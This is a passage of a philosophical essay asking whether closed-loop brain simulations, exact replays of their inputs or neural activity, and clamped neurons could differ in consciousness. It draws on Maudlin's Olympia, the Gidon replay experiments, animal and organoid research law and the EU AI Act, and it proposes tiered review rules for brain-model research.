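An engineer could respond by giving the mouse a simulated metabolism. Its energy would fall as it moved and rise as it ate, and the program would delete the mouse if its energy reached zero. This resembles what Di Paolo requires, because the mouse would have to act in time to survive. But food matters to an animal because its body turns the food into tissue. Eating would not rebuild any of the circuits or memory that keep the mouse's program running, and the programmer could just as easily make the program delete the mouse when it ate.

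In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say which relevant structure it lacks. Their own test for whether a simulation shares a brain's relevant organisation includes the boundary between agent, body and world, so they don't assume that the brain alone is enough. An autopoietic theorist can answer that the simulation lacks real self-production, and Kanai and Ma accept that digital simulation might fail if consciousness depends on metabolism. But the autopoietic theorist still lacks good evidence that it does. Every creature known to be conscious is alive and has a brain full of feedback, so we can't tell from these facts alone whether life or feedback is responsible.

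Di Paolo and others have also studied habits that are a little like organisms. Such a habit persists only because acting it out strengthens it, so it would fade if the animal stopped. A brain model with plasticity could develop these habits during a long closed-loop run, but not if every query started from the same saved copy. Anyone who counts them as a form of self-maintenance has a reason to take the virtual body more seriously. However, Di Paolo describes them as growing out of the life of an organism, and neither he nor Thompson is likely to accept them as a replacement for that life.

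## Replaying inputs and replaying neural activity

Animal experiments can't show whether experience requires control over what one senses, because animals with control always differ in other ways from animals without it. The kitten carried in a basket, for example, did not share the internal states of the kitten that walked. With a deterministic brain model, an experimenter can restore the exact starting state of a closed-loop run and supply the same inputs, so that the only difference is that the model's outputs no longer affect its inputs.

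### Repeating a run without the loop

Take a model whose activity is a single number, x. It moves a virtual body along a line towards food at position 4. The body's position is p, and the input u is the distance to the food, which becomes negative if the body goes past it:

u(t) = 4 − p(t)

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.5x(t+1)

At each step the model keeps half of its old activity and adds the input. The body then moves by half of the new activity. If x and p both start at 0, the closed-loop run begins like this:

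| Step | Input | Activity after the step | Position after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The experimenter now resets x to 0 and feeds in 4, 2, 0 and −1 from a file. The activity is again 4, 4, 2 and 0. A deterministic model with millions of neurons would also repeat its activity.

If consciousness depends only on what happens inside the model, then either both runs are conscious or neither is, and if the closed-loop run is painful, so is the replay. Anyone who judges the two runs differently must hold that consciousness depends partly on something outside the model.

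The experimenter could also replay the activity, by setting x to 4, 4, 2 and 0 regardless of the input or the previous activity. All three procedures produce the same activity until someone interferes. The next table gives the model's activity at steps 3 and 4 if, just after step 2, someone moves the body from position 4 to position 6 or raises the activity from 4 to 6.

| Procedure | No interference | Body moved | Activity raised |
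|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop run | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 3, 0 |
| Replay of inputs | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0.5 |
| Replay of activity | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

When the experimenter replays the inputs, the model no longer responds to the body's position, but its activity still depends on its earlier activity as usual. When the experimenter replays the neural activity, that dependence disappears too.

### Noise, efference copies and learning

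The match is exact only if the experimenter records everything that enters the model, including any random numbers. With new random numbers, the activity would drift from the original, but the file would still supply inputs that matched the original movements. A single disturbance halves at every step in the one-number model, but in a large network one extra spike can change many later ones. Even without deliberate randomness, a replay can differ from the original because parallel processors sometimes add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

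The argument remains a thought experiment for living brains, which are too noisy for a replay to match the original activity exactly. But noise alone is no reason to think a replay is less conscious, since two closed-loop runs with different noise would also differ from each other.

The experimenter doesn't need to record an efference copy separately if the model produces it internally, because the same activity will produce the same command and the same copy. If separate software calculates the copy, or the body sends back its running speed, the experimenter has to record those signals too. The mice that stood still while watching a replayed scene had weaker mismatch responses, but they lacked the running signal they would have had in a closed loop, so this result doesn't count against the argument.

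The replay still matches the original run if the model has plasticity, provided the experimenter also restores the original connection strengths. A model that learns to avoid walls during a closed-loop run will make the same changes to its connections during the replay, and will be just as good at avoiding walls afterwards. This is because the body affects the model's learning only through the signals the model receives, which the replay reproduces.

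### Replaying every neuron in a brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then imagine playing the recording back into the same neurons with voltage clamps, devices that hold a cell's voltage at a chosen value. This is already possible on a very small scale. When researchers replayed a recorded signal into one nerve cell of a squid, the next cell's response was "virtually indistinguishable" from its response to the original signal.

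During the replay, the woman presses the button again because the equipment is making her motor neurons fire, so the press is not evidence that she sees green.

The researchers then block every synapse. Her neurons fire exactly as before, since the clamps were already controlling them. Next, surgeons remove her visual cortex and keep it alive elsewhere while the replay continues in both parts. They could keep dividing the brain until every neuron was separate. Anyone who thinks the right pattern of firing is enough for experience has to accept that the scattered neurons see green. People who reject that conclusion have to explain what was lost and when, even though the firing never changed.

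*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* argues that recurrent-processing and workspace theories, as usually stated, give no reason for consciousness to disappear at any stage. If feedback matters because it makes certain neurons fire, the clamps can make them fire instead, and they can also reproduce the pattern of ignition. This seems a little unfair, because Lamme's theory is about stages of vision influencing one another, and in a workspace, information is available to a module only if the module can use it. While clamps set every neuron's voltage, the stages can't influence one another and the modules can't use the information. But the experiments behind these theories can't confirm that influence matters in addition to firing, because masking an image changes both.

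The answer is clearer under some other theories. Under integrated information theory, the woman loses consciousness as soon as the clamps take over. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, she may remain conscious until the surgery changes the field.

Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain with the heart. If someone replayed the activity of every heart muscle cell, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. They ask why consciousness should be different. One answer is that some activities depend on how the result is produced. A calculator that plays back a recorded "12" is not adding 7 and 5. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether experience is more like pumping or more like adding.

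Whether replay preserves experience would matter in a laboratory. If it does, replaying an animal's recorded agony would hurt the animal again. If replay removes experience, the animal would feel nothing, as if under anaesthetic, even if it cried out.

### A clamp that injects no current

The team later simulated a small version of the experiment in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025). Their artificial visual system has two input nodes and five cortical neurons, and each neuron receives signals from three of the others. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one node, which makes only one neuron fire. The researchers don't claim that five neurons are conscious, and they invite readers to substitute whatever computation they think consciousness requires.

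Each neuron's voltage was recorded under green light and then replayed in two ways. One method overwrote the neuron's voltage with the recording. The other used a simulated voltage clamp, which compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference. In darkness, the clamp supplied all the missing input. Under red light, it supplied only the input that the inactive node would have provided. Under green light, it injected no current because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording.

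In the green case, the neurons caused one another to fire just as they had without the clamp. The only difference was in what would have happened if the light had been red. The clamp would have made all five neurons fire anyway, so the network could no longer respond differently to different colours. The researchers call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that a functionalist has to say that the computation has changed, and that any experience that depended on it has changed or disappeared, even though the clamp did nothing to the neurons. They take this as evidence against functionalism.

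The simulation shows that an ordinary voltage clamp would work this way in a noiseless network, but the argument depends on the reasoning rather than the simulation. The same reasoning applies to the one-number model if a program checks x against the list 4, 4, 2, 0 and corrects x only when it differs from the list. In living tissue, random fluctuations would keep pushing the neurons away from the recording, so the clamp would rarely be completely idle.

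The researchers contrast the clamp with green glasses that turn all light green. The glasses also limit the network to the input for green, but they leave the computation intact, because the neurons would still respond differently if a red signal reached them. Replaying the inputs of a closed-loop run to a brain model is like putting the glasses on it.

### Maudlin's machine with idle parts

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already raised a similar problem by adding counterfactuals to a machine instead of removing them. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

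- Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the corresponding experience.
- A machine has no experience unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
- A machine's experience depends only on its physical activity at the time, so an object that does nothing to the machine can't affect it.

Maudlin imagines a machine called Klara, which runs the right program and stores its data in water troughs, each either full or empty. He notes which troughs Klara uses in one run and what it does to them. He then designs a simpler machine, Olympia, whose arm moves along the troughs, filling and emptying them in the same order. The arm would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs, so Olympia isn't running the program.

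Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and chains each float to a separate copy of Klara, held still by a wooden block. If a trough contains the wrong amount of water, the float moves, the chain pulls the block away, and that copy takes over from the arm. Olympia now gives the right response to any data, so it is running Klara's program. But during the original run every trough contains the expected amount of water, so no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

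Olympia should be conscious because it runs the right program. The copies of Klara do nothing, so removing them should not change whether it is conscious, but removing them leaves only an arm that computes nothing.

If the chains slowly rusted until they would snap if a float pulled them, nothing in the run would change. Yet on the computational theory, Olympia's toothache would suddenly stop. The theory also implies that cutting a synapse in someone's brain could end an experience in which that synapse played no part. Maudlin finds this unbelievable and concludes that running a program is not enough for consciousness. He thinks how the machine's parts actually affect one another matters too.

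The five neurons under green light do influence one another, so Maudlin's argument gives no reason to think an idle clamp would affect them. The case is different if the clamps overwrite every neuron. Maudlin considers a similar story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, which Gidon and colleagues later took as their starting point. In Zuboff's story, a device stimulates each neuron at the right moment. Maudlin points out that these neurons no longer run the same program, because neuron B would fire even if neuron A did not.

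### Why functionalists need counterfactuals

If a functionalist avoids these problems by counting only what a system did, and not what it would have done, then almost anything could run almost any program. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time, every ordinary physical system passes through states that someone could match to the steps of a program's run. For example, someone could label four successive states of a warming rock 4, 4, 2 and 0. The obvious objection is that the rock would not have followed the equations if the inputs had been different, but that is a counterfactual, which this functionalist ignores.

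Kanai and Ma therefore require the match to hold across the relevant range of inputs and disturbances, not just in one recorded run. This requirement excludes the rock and the overwritten brain. It seems to imply that an idle clamp also matters, at least if the clamp counts as part of the system.

Another reply is that Olympia isn't computing. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), a system computes only if its input actively causes the computation, and the water in the troughs doesn't drive Olympia's arm. This is a good answer to Maudlin, but it doesn't rule out computation in the clamp case, because the green light does make the five neurons fire.

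In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computation. A functionalist could develop this by saying that unused branches belong to the algorithm, while experience depends on what happens in a particular run. The functionalist would then need another way to exclude the rock, perhaps by requiring its parts to influence one another in the right pattern.

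Normally, if neuron A makes neuron B fire, B would not have fired without A. With the clamp attached, B would have fired anyway, which raises the question of whether A still causes it to fire. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case in which a man decides to commit an immoral act, unaware that an implant would have made him do it if he had changed his mind. Frankfurt concluded that the man was still responsible, and it is natural to say that his own decision caused the act. If so, A can cause B to fire even though the clamp was ready to do it. This seems the most plausible way for a functionalist to deny that an idle clamp affects experience, but it means giving up the usual view that a computation depends partly on what the system would have done in other circumstances.

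Supporters of integrated information theory can accept that an idle clamp reduces consciousness, because their theory is about what a system can do, whether or not it does it. On their view, a brain could be conscious while all its neurons were silent. *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails* objects that it is unclear what a system "could have" done. If an experimenter cools the colour area of someone's brain for a random length of time, the neurons there are inactive, but the cooling could have stopped at any moment, so arguably they could have been in a different state.

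### Which theories can tell the runs apart

In the next table, "same" means that a view's verdict on the run should match its verdict on the original closed-loop run. In the middle column, the model still controls its virtual body, and the idle clamp never has to correct the model's activity.

| What consciousness depends on | Inputs replayed | Idle clamp attached | Every neuron overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
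| Which neurons fire, and when | Same | Same | Same |
| Neurons actually influencing one another | Same | Same | Different |
| How neurons would respond to other signals | Same | Different | Different |
| The model actually steering its body | Different | Same | Different |

Recurrent-processing and workspace theories could fit any of the first three rows, depending on what their supporters mean by feedback and availability. Standard computational functionalism and integrated information theory fit the third row, although the latter would apply to the computer's hardware rather than the simulated neurons. The fourth row is the sensorimotor view that experience requires actual control. A functionalist who counts the environment as part of the computation would also judge the replay of inputs differently. On an autopoietic account, none of these runs is conscious unless the model is alive.

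Replaying a brain model's inputs is easy to confuse with replaying its neural activity. But doubts about whether a brain is conscious while a recording overwrites its neural activity don't carry over to a model that receives recorded inputs, because the model's neurons still influence one another and would respond differently if the inputs changed.

### Inputs that only a loop would produce

Closed-loop runs still matter in practice, despite the identical-input argument. The experimenter could replay 4, 2, 0 and −1 only because the closed-loop run had already produced those numbers. Someone could have guessed four numbers, but not ten minutes of video that matched every turn of a virtual mouse's head. An ordinary set of test images would probably produce quite different states in the model.

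An experiment could measure how much the fit between movement and sensation matters. The experimenter would run a model in a closed loop, replay its own inputs from the same starting state, and then give it the inputs from another copy's run, which would not fit its movements. If ignition or some other internal sign of consciousness appeared in the first two runs but not the third, that sign would depend on the fit. The loop would then matter indirectly, because it is the practical way to produce inputs that fit.

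Comparing a closed-loop run with its exact replay could not directly show that the loop matters, because any difference inside the model would mean that the experimenter had failed to record or restore something. Even a model that could talk would give the same reports in both runs. If it reported during the closed-loop run that it was steering around a wall, it would report this again during the replay, when the report would be false.

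An enactive theorist could say that the false report supports their view, because perceiving a wall is a relation to a real or virtual wall, and the replay lacks that relation. This is reasonable as an account of what the model knows. Maudlin allows that a newly created exact copy of his brain might be unable to think that ice is made of water, because it has never had contact with water. But he expects it to have the same experiences as he does. The loop could similarly determine what a model's states are about without affecting what they feel like, if they feel like anything.

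Suppose the experimenter switches from live to recorded inputs halfway through a run. If actual control is necessary for experience, the experience ends at the switch, but the model's activity, memories and later reports are the same as if the experience had continued. This resembles the toothache that stops when Olympia's chains rust. It is less strange because the virtual body was producing the model's inputs until the recording replaced it, whereas the chains never did anything during the run. The enactive theorist can point to a real difference in what causes each input, but still has to explain why the cause matters once the same input has arrived.

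## Rules that turn on how a brain or a model is run

A law that covered closed-loop runs but not exact replays of their inputs would treat runs with identical model activity differently. Lawmakers might still have practical reasons to write such a law. Rules for animals and brain tissue already depend partly on how scientists run an experiment, and some of the distinctions they draw might also work for brain models.

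### Anaesthesia in European animal law

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) protects live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, used in research. It applies to any procedure that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. Researchers need authorisation before they start, and the authority must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits.

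Each procedure also gets a severity class: non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe. Under the European Union's criteria, a procedure is non-recovery if researchers perform it entirely under general anaesthesia "from which the animal shall not recover consciousness". An operation that would be agonising for a waking animal can therefore be classed as non-recovery. *Surgical interventions*, by Norecopa, a Norwegian organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, quotes British guidance that also disregards how severe the steps of an operation would be in a conscious animal.

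The severity class of a project's procedures affects how much oversight the project gets. Authorities must reassess every project with severe procedures after it ends, but countries can waive this reassessment for most projects whose procedures are all mild or non-recovery. Experiments under anaesthesia still fall under the directive and need authorisation.

People who wake from general anaesthesia usually report no experience of the operation, which is a good reason to think that an anaesthetised animal doesn't suffer. Nobody has comparable evidence that a brain model stops having experiences when its outputs no longer move a body, so the comparison with anaesthesia gives little support for lighter rules on open-loop queries.

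An open-loop query is more like paralysis, and the volunteer paralysed with curare stayed conscious. The directive forbids researchers to give an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless it also has adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. A regulator who followed this precedent would want evidence about a model's internal activity before relaxing the rules for a model because it had no body.

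### Limits on the revived pig brains

The directive no longer protects an animal once researchers have killed it, and American rules have a similar gap. The Yale team that partly revived pig brains with the BrainEx system therefore had to set many of its own limits. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) report that the project did not need oversight from the university's animal research committee because it used no live animals, only brains from pigs already slaughtered for food.

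The team suppressed neural activity with drugs and monitored the surface of each brain with electrodes. They kept anaesthetics ready, and would have given them and cooled the brain if organised activity had spread across it. No such activity appeared, but the precautions were sensible because individual neurons could fire in slices cut from the brains after the drugs were washed out.

Stephen Latham, a bioethicist on the team, told National Geographic that restoring consciousness was "even sort of the opposite of a goal" (*Pig brains partially revived hours after death*, 2019). According to Medical Xpress (2019), everyone had agreed beforehand that experiments involving revived global brain activity could not go ahead without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight. Vrselja and colleagues recommend more extensive ethical review for any experiment that deliberately maintains such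 activity.

The team would have intervened because of what was happening inside the brains. The brains had no working eyes or muscles, but the team did not rely on this to rule out suffering.

Farahany, Greely and Giattino, in *Part-Revived Pig Brains Raise Slew of Ethical Quandaries*, asked for guidelines on how to detect consciousness in partly revived brains, when to use anaesthetics and how long to run the system. They thought anaesthetics should be mandatory in follow-up studies for now. They warned that an EEG alone is not enough to detect consciousness, because people under general anaesthesia nearly always have EEG activity. They suggested adding a magnetic pulse and measuring the complexity of the brain's response with a score called the perturbational complexity index.

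An engineer could easily disturb a brain model and calculate a similar score, but the score would be hard to interpret. Milford and colleagues raise this problem for DishBrain, noting that even human infants score differently from adults. A score that separates waking people from unconscious ones may mean something else in a flat layer of cells or in software.

### Guidelines for brain organoids

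The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes widely used guidelines for research on organoids. ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) exempts ordinary work on brain organoids from specialised ethics review, because there is no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. The ISSCR warns that ethical issues may arise as researchers let organoids mature for longer or join several together. The passage on organoids does not mention virtual bodies or closed loops.

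The latest update to the ISSCR guidelines changed only the section on embryo models and left the rest as published in 2021, a year before the DishBrain paper (ISSCR, 2025). Under these guidelines, a dish of human neurons grown from stem cells would probably have the same status whether it was playing Pong or resting.

The ISSCR limits how long some experiments can run. Researchers can keep a human embryo in culture for 14 days or until the primitive streak forms, whichever comes first. The streak is an early structure that marks where the body will develop. For embryo models made from stem cells, researchers must propose a time limit and report regularly to a committee, which should never approve an open-ended experiment.

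These are precedents for regulating how long a brain model runs, but embryos grow new structures over time, while a model with fixed connections does not.

More recent proposals focus on monitoring. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building Guardrails Together* (2026) summarises a conference of seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar, California, in November 2025. The participants wanted an international system to monitor continually for new capabilities that might cross ethical thresholds. The summary mentions experimental biocomputing, in which living neurons process information, but proposes no specific rule for it. Collins reports in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that many participants thought the field was moving too fast for "bright lines" or prohibitions.

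The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that panellists agreed organoids are not conscious, based on definitions that involve forming and keeping memories. Under those definitions, persistent state and plasticity would matter more than a body. But people with severe amnesia are conscious and form few lasting memories, so using memory to rule out suffering is risky.

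In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommends that regulators, funders and scientists write shared guidance, including a definition of sentience. Emily Jackson chairs the report's working group (LSE, *Professor Emily Jackson chairs major bioethics report on neural organoid research*, 2026). In Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, she says the guidance should identify features of a model, or "experimental steps", that may indicate that sentience could develop. Connecting an organoid to a virtual body could be one of these steps, although she doesn't mention it.

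The British Neuroscience Association (2026) reported in July that a cross-sector alliance would write the guidance. An Asia-Pacific ethical framework by Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, a group that includes the leader of the DishBrain study, calls for "proportionate responses to consciousness concerns". The announcement and the quoted phrase both leave open whether a closed loop is a reason for concern.

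### Precautions for brain emulations

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed assuming that a software emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal. Researchers would therefore treat an emulated mouse, for example, much as they would a real one, unless they had good evidence that it lacked the relevant capacities.

Sandberg points out that software allows unusually precise protections. Researchers could block the output of the simulated pain system, leave out parts of the brain, or run the emulation too briefly for it to have any experience. He warns that these protections depend on understanding what produces suffering, since blocking the known pain pathways might leave another source of distress.

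None of these protections requires disconnecting a virtual body. How much caution his principle supports also depends on how faithful the model is. It gives a strong reason for caution with an accurate emulation of a whole mouse brain, but a much weaker one with a network that only predicts the responses of visual neurons.

Eon Systems' March 2026 account of its virtual fly discusses the model's scientific limitations but not its welfare. The company says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and plans to ask for comments. Zanichelli and colleagues' survey doesn't cover ethics, but regulators could use its scales for plasticity, neuromodulation and other features. A higher score would show that a model had more of an animal's biology, which matters under Sandberg's principle even if no single feature proves experience.

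### Intended purpose and general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act (2024) offers two ways to assign responsibility for AI systems, although it was not written to protect them. Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose. A system intended for sorting job applications, for example, can count as high-risk because of that purpose. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents help establish what the intended purpose is.

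Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have other duties. They must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, whatever those companies plan to do. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A rule about closed loops would resemble the duties based on purpose, because the same brain model could be exempt in one experiment and need review in another. A rule about recurrence or a workspace would apply to the model however it was used. The AI Act also makes anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose responsible as its provider. A similar rule could make whoever attaches a brain model to a virtual body responsible for the consequences.

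The Act as it stands would be poorly suited to this purpose. It exempts systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and a fitted cortex model performs too few tasks to count as general-purpose.

### A sample rule and five cases

A research council could adopt the following rule for software built from data about an animal's nervous system:

- Researchers may perform open-loop queries without review.
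- Researchers need a committee's approval before they start a closed-loop run of a model with persistent state.

To decide which runs to review, the committee would only have to know where the inputs came from and whether anything carried over from one input to the next, so it wouldn't have to agree on a theory of consciousness. But the rule gives odd results in several ordinary cases.

A laboratory shows the fitted mouse model a million ten-second clips in a fixed order, without resetting the model's state between clips. This takes about 116 days of simulated time. The laboratory needs no approval for it, but would need approval to let the same model control a virtual mouse for two seconds.

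An engineer uses the model's predicted activity to move only a simulated eye while a film plays. The film doesn't change, but the model's output changes the image on the retina, so this is a closed-loop run and needs review. Replaying a real mouse's recorded eye movements doesn't need review. The council could exempt small effects, but it would then have to decide how small they must be. A sensorimotor theorist might also object to the exemption, because moving the eyes is one of the main ways people explore a scene.

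A laboratory could get approval for one closed-loop run, save the inputs and replay them a thousand times without further approval. If the original run was painful because of the model's internal activity, the replays would repeat that pain a thousand times without review. The council could extend the rule to replays of closed-loop runs, but then a file's origin would matter more than its contents, because an identical series of inputs written by hand would still be exempt.

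A hobbyist uses a simulation of a worm's 302 neurons to steer a toy robot. Under the sample rule, the run needs review if the simulated neurons keep any activity from one moment to the next. But the European directive doesn't cover experiments on real worms or flies, so the sample rule would protect a simulated worm more than a living one. Extending the rule to software that isn't based on an animal would worsen the problem, because the rule would then cover thermostats with one bit of memory.

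Wang and colleagues released a model of the MICrONS mouse that can run on an ordinary processor, although they recommend a graphics card. If someone else connects it to a virtual body, that person should need a committee's approval, since the original team only released a model for predicting neural responses. However, the committee might never find out about the virtual body. The developers could at least publish a description of the model's memory, plasticity and known limitations, much as the AI Act requires for general-purpose models.

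### Ways around the definitions

The rule also needs to define a run. Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly exchanges signals with its body every 50 milliseconds, and the input rates are already fixed between exchanges, so a researcher could describe a 20-second run as 400 separate open-loop queries. To prevent this, the council would have to treat everything between two resets as one run, and define a reset as a return to a state that doesn't depend on the model's earlier outputs. Otherwise, the researcher could save the model's state, close the program, load the state again a moment later, and count that as a reset.

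The definition of persistent state has a similar loophole. After every step, an engineer could copy the model's memory to a file, clear the model, and supply the copy as an extra input at the next step. The model would behave exactly as before, so the council would have to count the file as part of the model, even if it was on another computer. A virtual animal that kept track of things by moving objects around would be a harder case.

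Someone could also avoid an open-ended run by breaking it into separate episodes with real resets. That would shorten the longest possible experience, but not necessarily the total. If a million one-second clips each caused a second of pain, they would cause more than 11 days of pain in simulated time, even with a reset after each clip.

### Checking how researchers run a model

An inspector could verify an open-loop query by asking the laboratory to deposit its input file before the run. If the laboratory used a different file or changed the inputs during the run, the run's records would not match the deposited file. This check would not identify a replay of an earlier closed-loop run, because the laboratory would already have the complete input file.

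To test for a loop directly, the inspector could repeat the start of a run and then replace the model's outputs with different ones. If the later inputs differed from those in the original run, the model's outputs would have affected its inputs. Any random numbers would have to be the same in both runs, because different ones could also change the inputs.

The inspector could test for persistent state by showing the model the same clip after two different clips. In a model without random noise, different responses would mean that an earlier clip had left a trace. Identical responses would be weaker evidence that neither had, since a trace might affect only some later clips. Plasticity is easier to check, because the inspector can compare the connection strengths before and after a run.

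These checks need access to the laboratory's software, which limits what a regulator can do about private use. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. They estimate that a whole mouse brain model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, whereas the largest processor they mention has 288 gigabytes. For now, regulators could probably find the few organisations able to run a detailed mouse brain model more easily than they could find everyone with a fly model or the fitted model of mouse visual cortex.

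### The cost to research

A rule that discouraged closed-loop runs would make it harder to find errors that show up only when a brain model controls a body, such as when steering pathways turned the virtual fly the wrong way.

The burden of review would depend on whether the committee approved individual runs or whole projects. If it reviewed every run, the 180 main navigation runs in the fly study would have needed 180 decisions. Under the animal directive, an authority can approve a whole project for up to five years, and normally has 40 working days to decide. A similar system for brain models would be a nuisance for a small study, but probably manageable for a large one.

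Delays could also harm real animals. The directive requires researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory alternative to live animals wherever possible. If a brain model could replace some mouse experiments but required as much paperwork as they do, researchers would have less reason to develop it. Rules meant to prevent speculative suffering in software could then prolong the suffering of mice, which scientists already have good reason to believe is real.

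If an accurate mouse emulation can suffer, replacing one mouse with thousands of runs of the emulation is not obviously an improvement. Review would be most useful for emulations this accurate, and much less useful for a wheeled robot controlled by a worm model.

### What each theory says about using the loop

**Recurrent-processing theory.** A council that accepted this theory would do better to ask about the model's internal activity than about whether it runs in a closed loop. The best argument for reviewing closed loops is practical, since they may produce richer feedback than ordinary test images do, but a suitable film could produce it too.

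**Workspace theories.** The loop could be a rough warning sign, because engineers may build more capable models for closed-loop tasks. But the sample rule would not protect a model with a workspace during open-loop queries, and it would cover the virtual fly, which relies mostly on a hand-written steering rule.

Sensorimotor theories provide the strongest case for basing rules on whether a model runs in a closed loop. If experience requires actual control over what one senses, no test of the model's internal activity can replace a test for the loop. But if mastery of how movement changes what one senses is enough for experience, as dreams and paralysis suggest, even a sensorimotor theorist might not want to exempt every open-loop query from the rules.

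Most supporters of **autopoietic theories** would probably see no need to review long closed-loop runs, because the model and its virtual body aren't alive. Some could argue for review if they thought a virtual animal might develop self-sustaining habits. Supporters would have more reason to worry about living neural tissue, but no more so when it is connected to a computer game, since that doesn't make it more alive.

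One reason to review closed-loop runs doesn't depend on any of these theories. Before an open-loop query, a committee can check the inputs and remove any that seem likely to cause distress. In a closed-loop run, later inputs depend on what the model does, so the committee can't check them all beforehand. It could instead require monitoring and a condition for stopping, as the BrainEx team arranged for the pig brains. Knowing whether a run is closed-loop therefore helps a committee decide how to supervise it, even if the loop is weak evidence of whether the model can suffer.

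### Other triggers

The next table compares the sample rule with four alternatives. "Yes" means the run would need review. The content trigger applies if a model has a workspace or organised feedback between stages of sensory processing. Connection strengths are fixed in both the mouse model and the worm simulation.

| Case | Loop and persistent state | Model content | Persistent state | More than a minute without a reset | Plasticity |
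|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse model watches a million clips without a reset | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mouse model moves a simulated eye for ten seconds | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Researchers replay the inputs of a closed-loop run | No | Same as original | Same as original | Same as original | Same as original |
| Worm simulation steers a robot for an hour | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
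| Stranger gives the mouse model a virtual body for ten minutes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All four alternatives treat a replay like the original run, which is an advantage if experience depends on internal activity.

A content trigger comes closest to what recurrent-processing and workspace theories require, but it is the hardest to apply. Researchers would have to show the model textured figures, or images at many levels of contrast, and interpret the results. They would need to do this only once for each model version, whereas an inspector might have to check the inputs of every run. The council would also have to decide which theories to take seriously, and a model could still suffer for a reason the tests did not detect.

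Persistent state is easier to test for, but almost any simulation of spiking neurons has it. A rule based on it would cover so many harmless models that committees might stop looking closely at any of them.

A limit on run length is easy to understand if it is measured in simulated time, since a fast computer could run an hour of brain activity in a few minutes. However, recurrent processing and ignition both begin well within a second in people, so a one-minute limit can prevent a long experience but not a brief one.

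Plasticity matters because a painful run could change how a model responds afterwards, and because learning could give it abilities it lacked at the start. But an animal doesn't need to learn from pain to feel it, so plasticity would be a poor trigger on its own.

### A tiered rule

A council could combine these triggers and reserve full review for the runs that raise the most concern:

| Level | Which runs | What researchers do |
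|---|---|---|
| Exempt | The model has no workspace, organised sensory feedback, or circuits based on pain or reward; or it represents an animal that research law doesn't protect | Describe the model if they release it |
| Registered | The model has one of these features, its connection strengths are fixed, and each run lasts at most ten simulated seconds before a reset | Register the project and record how they run the model |
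| Reviewed | The model has one of these features and also has plasticity or longer runs; or the inputs are likely to activate its pain circuits | Get approval, monitor the model's activity and agree on when to stop |

If a run fits both of the last two levels, the stricter one applies. The ten-second limit is arbitrary. It would cap how long any distress could last without a reset, but it would not show that shorter runs were free of experience.

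Closing the loop would not by itself require full review. Researchers with a registered project would have to tell the committee before doing so, and the committee could move the project to the reviewed level if it couldn't predict what inputs the model would receive. Similarly, the animal directive requires researchers to get a new favourable evaluation if they change a project in a way that may harm the animals' welfare.

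This rule would exempt the existing fitted mouse model in all the earlier cases, including the million clips and the virtual body. A larger mouse model with a workspace would need review for the million clips, even without a body. A replay would get the same level as the original run unless the committee had raised the original's level only because its inputs were unpredictable. The worm robot would be exempt for the same reason that experiments on real worms are outside the directive.

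That last exemption is convenient, but it depends on the law being right about which animals can suffer. If the European Union protected insects, the council would have to reconsider the virtual fly too. It could start with the EU's method for classifying animal experiments, which is based on the most severe effects an individual animal is likely to experience. For a fly model, the committee would first have to decide whether a simulated punishment signal that weakens some connections is a severe effect or only a change in a few numbers.
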